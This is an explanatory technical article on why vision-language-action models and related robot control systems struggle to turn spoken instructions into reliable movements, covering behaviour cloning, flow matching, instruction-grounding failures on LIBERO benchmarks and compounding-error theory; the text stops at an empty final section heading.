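# Why turning language instructions into reliable robot actions is harder than generating text

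## How a robot turns an instruction into movement

In language-conditioned robot control, a person tells a robot what to do in ordinary words, and a learned model turns those words and camera images into movement. Since 2023, most such systems have used a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers usually make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. There are two other designs. A world-action model (WAM) predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. The other design connects a robot to a general-purpose language model that was not built to control robots. Researchers were already using language models to write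 robot programs in 2022, and by autumn 2026 one general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was outscoring specialised robot models on several benchmarks.

All three handle objects less reliably than a language model handles text. The reasons lie at different points along a chain that runs from the instruction to the motors and back through the cameras, so it helps to follow one instruction all the way round: "put the pen in the holder". (It is close to a real test item. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, list nearly the same task among their harder pick-and-place tests.)

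### From the sentence to an action

Suppose the robot is a single arm on a table, with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and another camera above. The pen lies next to the holder. The system receives the sentence, the camera images and the current angles of the arm's joints, and must convert them into vectors of the same kind before one network can process them together. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how a VLA from the startup Physical Intelligence does this. Image encoders turn the pictures into vectors in the same space as the word vectors, and a further layer projects the joint angles into that space. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then combines them, so that both the word "pen" and the patch of image showing the pen can affect the result.

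The result is an action: say, two centimetres forward, one centimetre down, a few degrees of wrist rotation, gripper open. Roboticists call the function that goes from observations to actions a *policy*. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, write it as a probability distribution,

$$\pi(a_t \mid i, x_0, \dots, x_t),$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $x_0, \dots, x_t$ are the camera images from the first step up to the present step $t$, and $a_t$ is the next action. The system samples an action, carries it out and repeats, until the policy outputs a special "terminate" command or the allotted steps run out. One such attempt is a *rollout*. It counts as 1 if the robot did what the instruction asked and 0 if it did not.

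An action has meaning only for a particular *embodiment*, which is a robot's body with its joints, gripper, sensors and controllers. One of the single arms in π0's training data needs 8 numbers per action. Black and colleagues represented each action, for every robot, as a vector of 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. They set the numbers that a smaller robot doesn't use to zero.

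The policy learns from *demonstrations*: recordings of successful attempts, usually with a person steering the robot remotely. The standard method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to reproduce the person's actions. Given a set $D$ of demonstrations, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid i, x_0, \dots, x_t)$$

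as small as possible. That happens when the policy gives a high probability to whatever the person did at each step. The formula contains no term for the pen being in the holder. Success comes in only through the choice of data, because every recording in $D$ ends well.

### From a gripper target to joint torques, and round again

A low-level controller turns the policy's output into movement by setting the torque (turning force) of the motor in each joint of the arm. It updates these torques hundreds of times a second, much faster than a large network can run. The controller is conventional control software and receives no words or images.

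One common arrangement works through the joints. In the setup of *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the policy outputs a gripper target 15 times a second. Software works out which joint angles would bring the gripper there, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. A second loop, running 1,000 times a second, then computes the torques:

$$\tau = K_q\,(q_d - q) + K_{\dot q}\,(\dot q_d - \dot q).$$

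Here $q$ holds the seven measured joint angles and $q_d$ the desired ones, the dots mark the corresponding speeds, and the two $K$s are fixed gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that keeps it from overshooting. In that setup, the gain for the first joint is 40, so an error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) produces a torque of 2 newton metres.

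Other systems attach the spring to the gripper instead of the joints. *IMPACT* (2026) gives the rule as

$$w = K e - D \dot{x},$$

where $e$ is the gap between the desired and the actual position and orientation of the gripper, $\dot{x}$ is the gripper's velocity, $K$ and $D$ are stiffness and damping, and $w$ is the push and twist that the gripper should exert. Leaving aside corrections for gravity and the arm's own inertia, the motor torques follow from $\tau = J^{\top} w$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, relates joint speeds to gripper speed, and its transpose converts a force at the gripper into torques at the joints.

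The choice between gripper targets and joint targets affects learning as well as motion. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gripper targets, with 10 targets and 500 torque commands a second, and reports substantially worse policies under joint-space control. That result comes from policies that learned by trial and error. Other work uses different controls. For example, Ye and colleagues' model outputs changes in joint position.

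In either version, the controller pushes the gripper toward the target but may not get it there. If the tip of the pen catches on the rim of the holder, the gripper stops short and the controller keeps pushing to close the gap.

Suppose, though, that the fingers close and lift the pen off the table. The scene now differs from the last image because the gripper hides half the pen from the camera above, and the pen may have swivelled in the grip. The policy gets no separate signal that the grasp worked. It receives the next images and joint angles, outputs the next action, and repeats this until the pen drops into the holder. This is *closed-loop* control, in which new observations correct the action while it is under way. In open-loop control, the robot would run through a fixed sequence of movements without new images. Closed-loop control allows the robot to recover from a slip, but a slightly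 wrong movement also affects the input for the next one.

### RT-2: movements written as numbers

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used existing vision-language models, with no new parts, to generate robot actions as text. Each action was a string of eight whole numbers: one for ending the attempt, three for the gripper's displacement along each axis, three for its rotation, and one for the opening of its fingers. The last seven represent continuous quantities, so the range of each was divided into 256 equal bins and the bin number was used in the string. If an axis covered ten centimetres, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. One string in the paper is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

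The input was a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take, in this case to put the pen in the holder. The output was a string of numbers. After the robot moved a little, a new image went in with the same question, and another string came out. According to Lee, a comparable task takes dozens of these rounds.

With actions in this form, training a language model in the ordinary way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), was also behaviour cloning. Brohan and colleagues mixed the robot data with the original web data, keeping robot data at between half and two thirds of the mix, and found that the model generalised better than when trained on robot data alone. While the model was controlling a robot, they blocked every token that did not stand for a valid action.

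The demonstrations used to train RT-2 came from the earlier RT-1 project, in which people steered 13 robots in office kitchens over 17 months. They made about 130,000 recordings covering more than 700 instructions. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second over the network.

In some 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, a model with only 35 million parameters. It did about twice as well as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. So the web training helped the model recognize objects and understand what words refer to, but Brohan and colleagues report that its physical skills stayed within those in the demonstrations. In one failure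 during a tabletop pushing test, the robot went to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table when pushed.

### Continuous actions by flow matching

Writing movements as tokens forces the model to round every quantity to a bin and produce the numbers one after another. Many later VLAs output continuous values instead, using diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. Both methods turn random noise into an action over several steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. π0, which uses flow matching, joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a network of 300 million called the "action expert". Black and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. It predicts the next 50 actions together, as a group called an action chunk.

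To train such a model, take a chunk $A$ from a demonstration, a chunk $\epsilon$ of random noise of the same size, and a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Mix them:

$$A_s = s A + (1-s)\,\epsilon.$$

At $s=0$ this is pure noise and at $s=1$ it is the demonstrator's action. The straight line from one to the other has the direction $A - \epsilon$, and the network learns to predict that direction from the mixture:

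$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A,\,o,\,\epsilon,\,s}\left[\,\left\| v_\theta(A_s, o, s) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^2\,\right].$$

Here $o$ is the observation that goes with the chunk (images, instruction and joint angles), and $v_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. The double bars give the length of the difference between prediction and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of $s$.

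On the robot there is no $A$ to start from. The system draws noise, sets $s = 0$ and moves step by step in the predicted direction:

$$A_{s+\delta} = A_s + \delta\, v_\theta(A_s, o, s).$$

π0 takes ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$. If the network predicted $A - \epsilon$ exactly each time, the ten steps would add up to $\epsilon + (A - \epsilon) = A$.

Papers use different sign conventions. Ye and colleagues use the one just given. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) put the clean action at 0 and the noise at 1, so their target is noise minus action. Black and colleagues print that same target but put the noise at 0 and the action at 1. Their stepping rule would then move away from the action, so this is presumably an error in the write-up.

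Starting from noise lets the network produce one of several possible paths instead of their average. Suppose a mug stands between the pen and the holder, and half the demonstrators went round it on the left and half on the right. A network trained with squared error to predict a single path would learn the average, which runs into the mug. In flow matching, the first steps also move towards the average. But as the partly denoised chunk comes to resemble one of the two routes, the predicted direction turns towards that route, and the final chunk goes left or right.

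### Two other designs

A world-action model also predicts how the scene will change. For the pen, it generates something like a short video of the gripper lowering the pen into the holder, along with the matching movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) expresses this as a joint distribution $p(\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H},\, a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_t, i)$, in which $o_t$ is the current observation, $i$ the instruction, $\hat{o}$ the predicted observations over the next $H$ steps and $a$ the actions; a VLA outputs only the actions. DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter model of Ye and colleagues, adapts a video generator to predict both video and actions with one network, trained with a flow-matching loss that covers both. After each chunk of movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so that prediction errors do not accumulate.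 Other systems generate the video first and use a second network to infer the movements that would produce it, or skip the video and pass on only the video model's internal features. Some fit the name more loosely because they predict the future only in training. GR-1, according to *Physical AI* (2026), learns from predicting future frames but needs to output only actions on the robot.

A *harness* is the software that connects a general-purpose model to a robot's cameras, tools and controllers. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the harness sends GPT-6 Astra images and the robot's state, and the model returns a gripper position, which worked better than returning joint angles. A conventional controller then moves the arm, and the model assesses new images before giving its next command. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct control,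 as distinct from writing a program that generates the actions or training a separate policy in simulation. The programming approach goes back to Code as Policies, a system from 2022. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) attributes its limits to language models that programmed poorly and an open-loop design that left no way to debug the code, while *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) points to the weak spatial perception of models at the time. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which one model chooses a tool such as pick-and-place, receives the outcome and chooses the next tool, while a programming agent writes the tools and revises them after failures.

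### Text and movement side by side

The table compares a model that writes a reply with a robot that moves a pen. The examples in the last two rows come from tests in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, where a cup tipped over and spilled, a peg fell out of reach, and GPT-6 Astra reported a mug as hung because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image.

| | Generating text | Moving a robot |
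|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that people had already written; 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 | Recordings that someone must make on a robot; about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2 |
| Form of the output | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary | Positions, angles and gripper openings for one embodiment |
| Feedback from the world | None needed between one token and the next | Every action changes the scene, and the sensors show only part of the change |
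| Time limits | A late answer is still the same answer | The scene can change while the model computes |
| Reversibility | Delete and write again | Spilt liquid stays spilt, and a dropped part may be out of reach |
| Ease of checking | The whole output is on the page | Someone must inspect the scene, and a camera image can mislead |

Simulation can remove some of these differences. In Wang and colleagues' standard setting, the simulation pauses while the model reasons, but the model cannot reset it. In another setting, the simulation keeps running while the model reasons, and a third allows unlimited resets.

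A language agent that runs code also belongs partly in the right-hand column. It gets feedback from the programs it starts, may have to act before a deadline, and can delete a file or send a message that it cannot take back. The agents in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* belong in both columns because the model that moves the arm also has access to the web, the file system and the desktop.

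## Whether the robot follows the words or only the scene

A policy can score well on a test without using its instruction. If the images alone show what the demonstrator did next, a policy that doesn't use the instruction can reach the same low behaviour-cloning loss as one that does.

### When the image gives the task away

Suppose a table holds a pen, a pen holder, a sponge and a bowl. Operators record 100 demonstrations there, all with the instruction "put the pen in the holder". If someone then asks the trained robot to put the sponge in the bowl, it may well pick up the pen again, because nothing in the recordings required the policy to connect the instruction with the pen.

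Write $o$ for the images, $i$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid o, i) = p(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(i \mid a, o)}{p(i \mid o)}.$$

At this table the instruction is certain as soon as the image is known. Both parts of the fraction equal 1, and $p(a \mid o, i)$ collapses to $p(a \mid o)$. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the same limit in terms of information:

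$$I(i; a \mid o) \le H(i \mid o).$$

The left side measures how much the words and the action reveal about each other once the image is known. It cannot exceed the right side, which measures how uncertain the instruction is when only the image is known. For the 100 pen recordings, the right side is zero.

If half of the recordings show the sponge going into the bowl, the uncertainty rises to one bit, and a policy that uses only images must guess. It has to guess only once, because when the gripper is above the pen, the image again shows which task it is. If the choice falls in one step out of 50, guessing adds just $\ln 2 / 50 \approx 0.014$ to the average loss per step, although the robot does the wrong task half the time. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

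Lian and colleagues trained a model with every instruction masked out and compared it with the same design trained on both images and instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks from RoboCasa, the image-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time and the full model 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, the most common simulated benchmark for VLAs. In three of its four suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the image-only model succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the full model. In the fourth suite, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. The image-only model's success rate there fell to 9.8%, about what guessing one task in ten would give, while the full model reached 97.4%.

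Their third experiment used recordings of real robots, including those from the RT-1 project. The image-only model reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher, but the models' success rates differed far more. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training scenes, the image-only model almost never succeeded, while the full model succeeded 55.2% of the time. They suggest that the image-only model had learned to link actions to details such as the lighting or the background. Both models faced the same change of scenery, so the words must have helped the full model learn something that still applied in the simulation.

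That model never received instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested VLAs trained on both images and instructions, and deleted the instruction at test time. On LIBERO, π0.5, the successor to π0, still completed 51.7% of its tasks, down from 96.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of an open-source VLA, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. So ordinary VLAs also rely on images, but how much they do varies greatly between models trained for the same tasks.

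### Same scene, different instruction

Deleting the words is an artificial test. Fang and colleagues also gave the models new instructions that the robot could carry out in the familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one, which it had not been told to do, in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of scenes, removing the old task's object raised π0.5's success on the same new instructions from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model could often do the new task, but the familiar object led it to attempt the old one instead.

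A real robot arm showed the same pattern. Fang and colleagues placed three identical white cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. The robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one.

The best-known test of this kind is *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The original LIBERO benchmark tests a policy on its training tasks with barely visible changes in position. LIBERO-PRO changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO scored at or near zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", the models produced nearly the same movements.

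The zeros for changed tasks need correcting because the released test code took the instruction from a file name that still contained the original sentence, according to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026). If the new task was to move a plate instead of a bowl, the code gave the policy the instruction for the bowl but scored it on moving the plate, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have scored zero. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with the correct sentences. The table compares their results for π0.5 with the public leaderboard's figures for changed tasks, as quoted in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). All numbers are success rates in percent.

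| LIBERO suite | Original task | Same task, reworded | New task, leaderboard | New task, correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 1 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 1 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 1 | 17.0 |

Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which sentence each leaderboard entry used. They cite an independent check in which π0.5 averaged 4% on new tasks with the file-name sentences and 26% with the correct ones. Both scores are far below those on the original tasks. The new tasks are feasible, since a scripted program that read the correct sentence and knew the exact object positions completed 90 of 100 new tasks in the Object suite.

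The high scores on reworded instructions are weaker evidence that the robot follows the words than they seem, because a rewording may change only the verb. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) gives "grab the mug" for "pick up the mug" as an example from LIBERO-PRO. Another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food", so the policy must work out what the phrase refers to.

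Predicting how the scene will change is not enough either. PatchWAM, the world-action model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), scored 96.8% on reworded instructions but 5.0% on new tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports between 31% and 58% on new tasks, depending on the suite. The faulty sentences may explain some of that difference. By contrast, Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. They say it comes close to full success on changed tasks and positions with its strongest model.

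### Words that select a memorised movement

To see what π0.5 did when it failed, Chen and colleagues labelled 381 attempts with altered instructions or scenes. In 27% the robot did what the new situation required, or nearly so. In 69% it did something familiar, usually the original task, sometimes another task from the demonstrations, and occasionally a mixture. The remaining 4% were incoherent. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed with the first about 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar or correct.

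These results suggest that the policy responds to language but can select the wrong memorised task. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction at once, the robot switched to another memorised task in 21 of 30 attempts. It also responded to what it saw. In nine attempts, another object stood near the named object's usual place, shifted by 10 centimetres. The robot adjusted for the shift every time and picked up the wrong object.

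In most LIBERO suites, either the sentence or the scene is enough to identify the task. A policy can therefore use one of them as a label for a stored movement, and it would be impossible to tell from the training data whether it does this or looks for the named object. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up to LIBERO-PRO, is therefore more careful than the original, noting that odd behaviour of this kind does not by itself establish memorisation.

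### Making the words necessary

The direct remedy is to train on data in which the robot needs both the image and the sentence to determine the action. Chen and colleagues built such data from existing LIBERO demonstrations by mirroring or shifting the scene, replaying the transformed movement and keeping the attempts that worked. The same sentence then required different movements in different scenes. Training on this data raised π0.5's average success on new tasks from 21% to 28%. Success with swapped positions rose more, from 36% to 59%.

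In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the policy could no longer determine which movement was right. Every instruction in the Spatial suite mentions a bowl, and in the final version the trained robot still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else.

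Singh and Kanjilal rearranged the LIBERO scenes more thoroughly, added 20 paraphrases per instruction and gave their small policy an explicit list of objects and positions. The policy averaged 52% on new tasks, twice π0.5's corrected score. Nearly all the gain came from the Object and Long suites, and the policy did slightly worse than π0.5 on Spatial and Goal.

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, keeps the existing data and changes the training objective. They add 64 special tokens that collect information for the action module. The language model processes its input from left to right, so special tokens placed before the instruction contain only visual information, while those placed after it can also contain information from the instruction. Training uses both orders, and an extra term rewards the model when the instruction is easier to predict from the image and the special tokens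 together than from the image alone. On SimplerEnv, this raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%, compared with 57.5% for the special tokens without the new objective. In a test with real vegetables on a table, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts.

Fang and colleagues intervene only when the robot is running. They compute one action with the instruction, $a_{o,i}$, and one without it, $a_o$, and exaggerate the difference:

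$$a = a_o + \omega\,(a_{o,i} - a_o).$$

Suppose the pen is on the left, the sponge is on the right and the instruction names the sponge. The policy moves 6 centimetres left without the words and 1 centimetre left with them. Fang and colleagues multiply this 5-centimetre difference by $\omega$, which they set to 1.5 for π0.5, so the robot moves $-6 + 1.5 \times 5 = 1.5$ centimetres to the right. The method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% with a separately trained image-only model. Larger values of $\omega$ strengthen the effect of the words but eventually make the movements inaccurate. Calculating both movements instead of one also adds about 50 milliseconds per action chunk.

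### Damage from an untrained action module

All these remedies depend on the model still understanding the words, but training it to control a robot can destroy part of that understanding. Lian and colleagues gave their ordinary VLA a mathematics problem, and its answer degenerated into repetitive gibberish. Its vision-language model could solve the problem before the robot training.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the damage to the way developers attach the action module. The vision-language model arrives with years of text and images behind it, while the action module starts from random numbers. Let $h$ be the features that the vision-language model passes to the action module, $\theta$ the vision-language model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the action loss. Joint training changes $\theta$ according to

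$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor passes through the action module. At the start of training, it reflects the module's random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that it later reflects whatever visual shortcuts the module has learned. Such shortcuts are easy to find because each recording pairs many images and actions with a single sentence. The resulting updates overwrite what the vision-language model had learned about language.

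*Knowledge insulation* blocks this path. The action module still receives $h$, but training sets $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial h$ to zero before it reaches the vision-language model. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), models trained this way followed instructions better than π0, which had difficulty doing so. The method can also include further training on ordinary images and text, much as RT-2 kept web data in its training mix.

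APT starts with the action module instead. In the first stage, the module learns to predict actions from images alone, while the vision-language model stays fixed. In the second stage, Xu and colleagues add layers that bring in the instruction and train the whole policy. The first stage teaches $p(a \mid o)$, which is the source of the trouble, but it is meant to train the module to move before the words arrive, so that it no longer sends back updates based on random weights.

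Xu and colleagues compared the ingredients on simulated pick-and-place tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training method | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training from random weights | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Gradients stopped | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Action module pretrained, gradients stopped | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
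| Action module pretrained, joint training | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Stopping the gradients made no clear difference by itself, while pretraining the action module helped in every column. The second row lacks the additional image-and-text training, so this result is not conclusive evidence against knowledge insulation. π0.5, which has both, scored 84, 70, 86 and 50.

On a real arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts with unfamiliar objects, containers or surroundings, and π0.5 succeeded in 36. APT's lead on LIBERO-PRO is doubtful. Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 27% for APT over changed positions and tasks, against 11% for π0.5, but their figures for π0.5 match the leaderboard's. With Chen and colleagues' corrected scores, π0.5 averages about 26%, which would remove nearly all of the difference.

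### Explaining the next action

*ARC*, an anonymously released training recipe, adds written reasoning between the instruction and the movement. An automatic pipeline annotated 1.2 million frames from about 75,000 existing demonstrations. Each annotation, or trace, describes the current state, why the next action is appropriate, what it should achieve, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. The policy then learns to predict the demonstrated action from the images, the instruction and the trace. For π0.5, training also includes traces that contradict the demonstration, with a loss term intended to make the policy depend on the trace's content.

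While the robot works, a separate vision-language model writes new traces, about once a second in one example. The policy uses the latest trace and keeps sending 15 actions a second.

On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, ARC raised the success rate of π0.5 from 28.0% to 45.3% and that of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model, from 36.8% to 48.8%. The gains were larger on tasks chosen because they require reasoning, where Cosmos3-Nano-Policy rose from 11.0% to 61.0% in simulation and π0.5 rose from 9.5% to 91.7% on a real robot. The improved systems also use a second model during the task, so the gains do not come from better training alone.

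### Instructions that leave things open

A policy that makes full use of every word can still do the wrong thing, because people often leave out what matters. "Clear the table" does not specify what to move (the plates, certainly, but perhaps not the newspaper), where to put it, or how carefully to handle it. If $T$ stands for one fully specified task, the policy in effect averages over the possible readings:

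$$p(a \mid o, i) = \sum_T p(a \mid o, T)\,p(T \mid o, i).$$

A specific instruction puts nearly all the weight on one $T$, while a vague one spreads it over several, so the training data determine which reading is most likely. If the operators usually put dishes in a grey tub, a robot that sees a grey tub will probably use it. The scene again determines the action, this time because the instruction doesn't specify it. A policy such as π0 can't ask for clarification, as a chatbot could, because it outputs only movements.

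RoboLab-120 tests this with vague, default and specific wordings. In ARC's results, both base policies did worse as the instructions became less explicit. The scores quoted above are for the default wording, so the unaided policies failed at most tasks even when the instructions weren't vague. With traces, success depended less on the wording, probably because the background model turns a loose request into a definite next step before the policy acts on it. However, the background model may not choose the interpretation the person had in mind. The "avoid" entry in a trace can also add some of the cautions that the instruction leaves out, although a success rate alone would not show whether the robot set a plate down too hard.

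## How small errors grow during a movement

Even after a policy identifies the right task, it must carry out hundreds of small actions in a row. Behaviour cloning makes each action close to the demonstrator's, but rarely identical. If the gripper stops two millimetres to the left of the pen, the next camera image differs slightly from every image in the demonstrations. The next action is then likely to be a little worse, which makes the following image differ more. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use, and in this case the policy's own actions cause it.

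### One mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. In a simple version of their argument, an attempt lasts $T$ steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step as long as the robot stays in states like those in the demonstrations. After the first mistake, the robot is in a state that never appeared in the demonstrations. Nothing in the training limits the error rate there, so in the worst case the policy makes a mistake at every remaining step.

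The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e$, and such a mistake spoils $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected cost of at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{e\,T^2}{2}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, which is ten seconds of movement for a robot that receives 50 commands a second, the sum is about 125 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$. Doubling the length of the attempt quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

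The sum is a slight overestimate, because a robot that has already gone wrong cannot make its first mistake again. The exact calculation gives an average of about 107 lost steps per attempt, but 61% of attempts contain no mistake, and the other 39% lose 271 steps on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state formally that the extra cost is at most $T^2 e$, or 250 in this example. They add that the cost does grow quadratically for some problems. It need not grow that fast for every problem, since many mistakes lead back to familiar states.

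### Physics can shrink an error or magnify it

Counting mistakes leaves out their size, which matters a great deal for a moving arm. Let $x_t$ be the distance in millimetres between the gripper and the place where the demonstrator would have had it. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds a new error of 0.1 millimetres:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + 0.1.$$

If the error starts at zero, it is $0.1\,(a^n - 1)/(a - 1)$ after $n$ steps. With $a = 1.05$, it reaches about 261 millimetres after 100 steps, leaving the gripper far from the pen. With $a = 0.95$, it stays just below 2 millimetres, however long the movement lasts. With $a = 1$, the errors add up to 10 millimetres after 100 steps. The policy is equally accurate at each step in all three cases.

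Pushing a box shows how $a$ can exceed 1. A push slightly off centre turns the box, which puts the next push further off centre. The spring-like controller that drives an arm shrinks errors instead, by pulling the gripper back towards its target. Control engineers call a system *stable* if disturbances die out like this. But the policy sets the target, and if it responds to a small offset by moving the target the wrong way, errors can grow even on an arm that is stable by itself.

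### When a longer task costs nothing extra

The quadratic result holds the error rate fixed while the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that a longer demonstration also contains more information about the expert. They analyse whole attempts instead of single steps and bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere along the way. With $n$ demonstrations, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is on the order of

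$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where the older analysis had an additional factor of $T$. If the reward is 1 for a pen in the holder and 0 otherwise, the length of the task drops out altogether. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. It also assumes training with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for behaviour cloning with tokens. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the task.

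### Why continuous movements are harder to copy

A policy will almost never reproduce a movement exactly, although it can do so with a token. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this undermines the earlier guarantees. Given $n$ points on a smooth curve, a learner can estimate the other points to within about $1/n$ and still get none of them exactly right. A bound on the chance of departing from the expert at all is then useless, because that chance is 1. Sorting movements into bins, as RT-2 does, makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can also grow during the movement.

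Their main theorem concerns systems that look harmless. Disturbances die out when the expert is in control, and also when nobody is. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner may use any training method, but must produce a smooth policy that looks only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If $e_n$ is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states, then for each such method there is a system on which the error in use is at least proportional to

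$$1.05^{T} e_n,$$

up to a ceiling. After 100 steps the factor is about 131. Because the theorem restricts the policy and not the training, it also covers reinforcement learning from recorded demonstrations.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In a numerical example based on this construction, one system multiplies a sideways error by $1.2 + k$ at each step and the other by $-0.95 + k$, where $k$ is the strength of the policy's response to that error. The expert uses $k = -1.2$ in the first system and $k = 0.95$ in the second, which removes the error in a single step. But the demonstrations contain no sideways errors, so the learner cannot tell which response is right. The two factors are always 2.15 apart, so they cannot both lie between $-1$ and $1$, and errors grow in at least one system whatever $k$ the learner chooses. Sending no commands would be safe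 in both systems, but copying the expert's visible movements cancels the effect that makes inaction safe.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. As training went on, the policy's loss on unseen demonstrations fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than all the learned policies. They also prove that when a system is unstable without constant correction, errors can grow like $2^T$, and no method that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone can prevent this in every case.

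These theorems prove that there are cases where errors grow exponentially, but they don't establish that putting a pen in a holder is one of them. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, yet it showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

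### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

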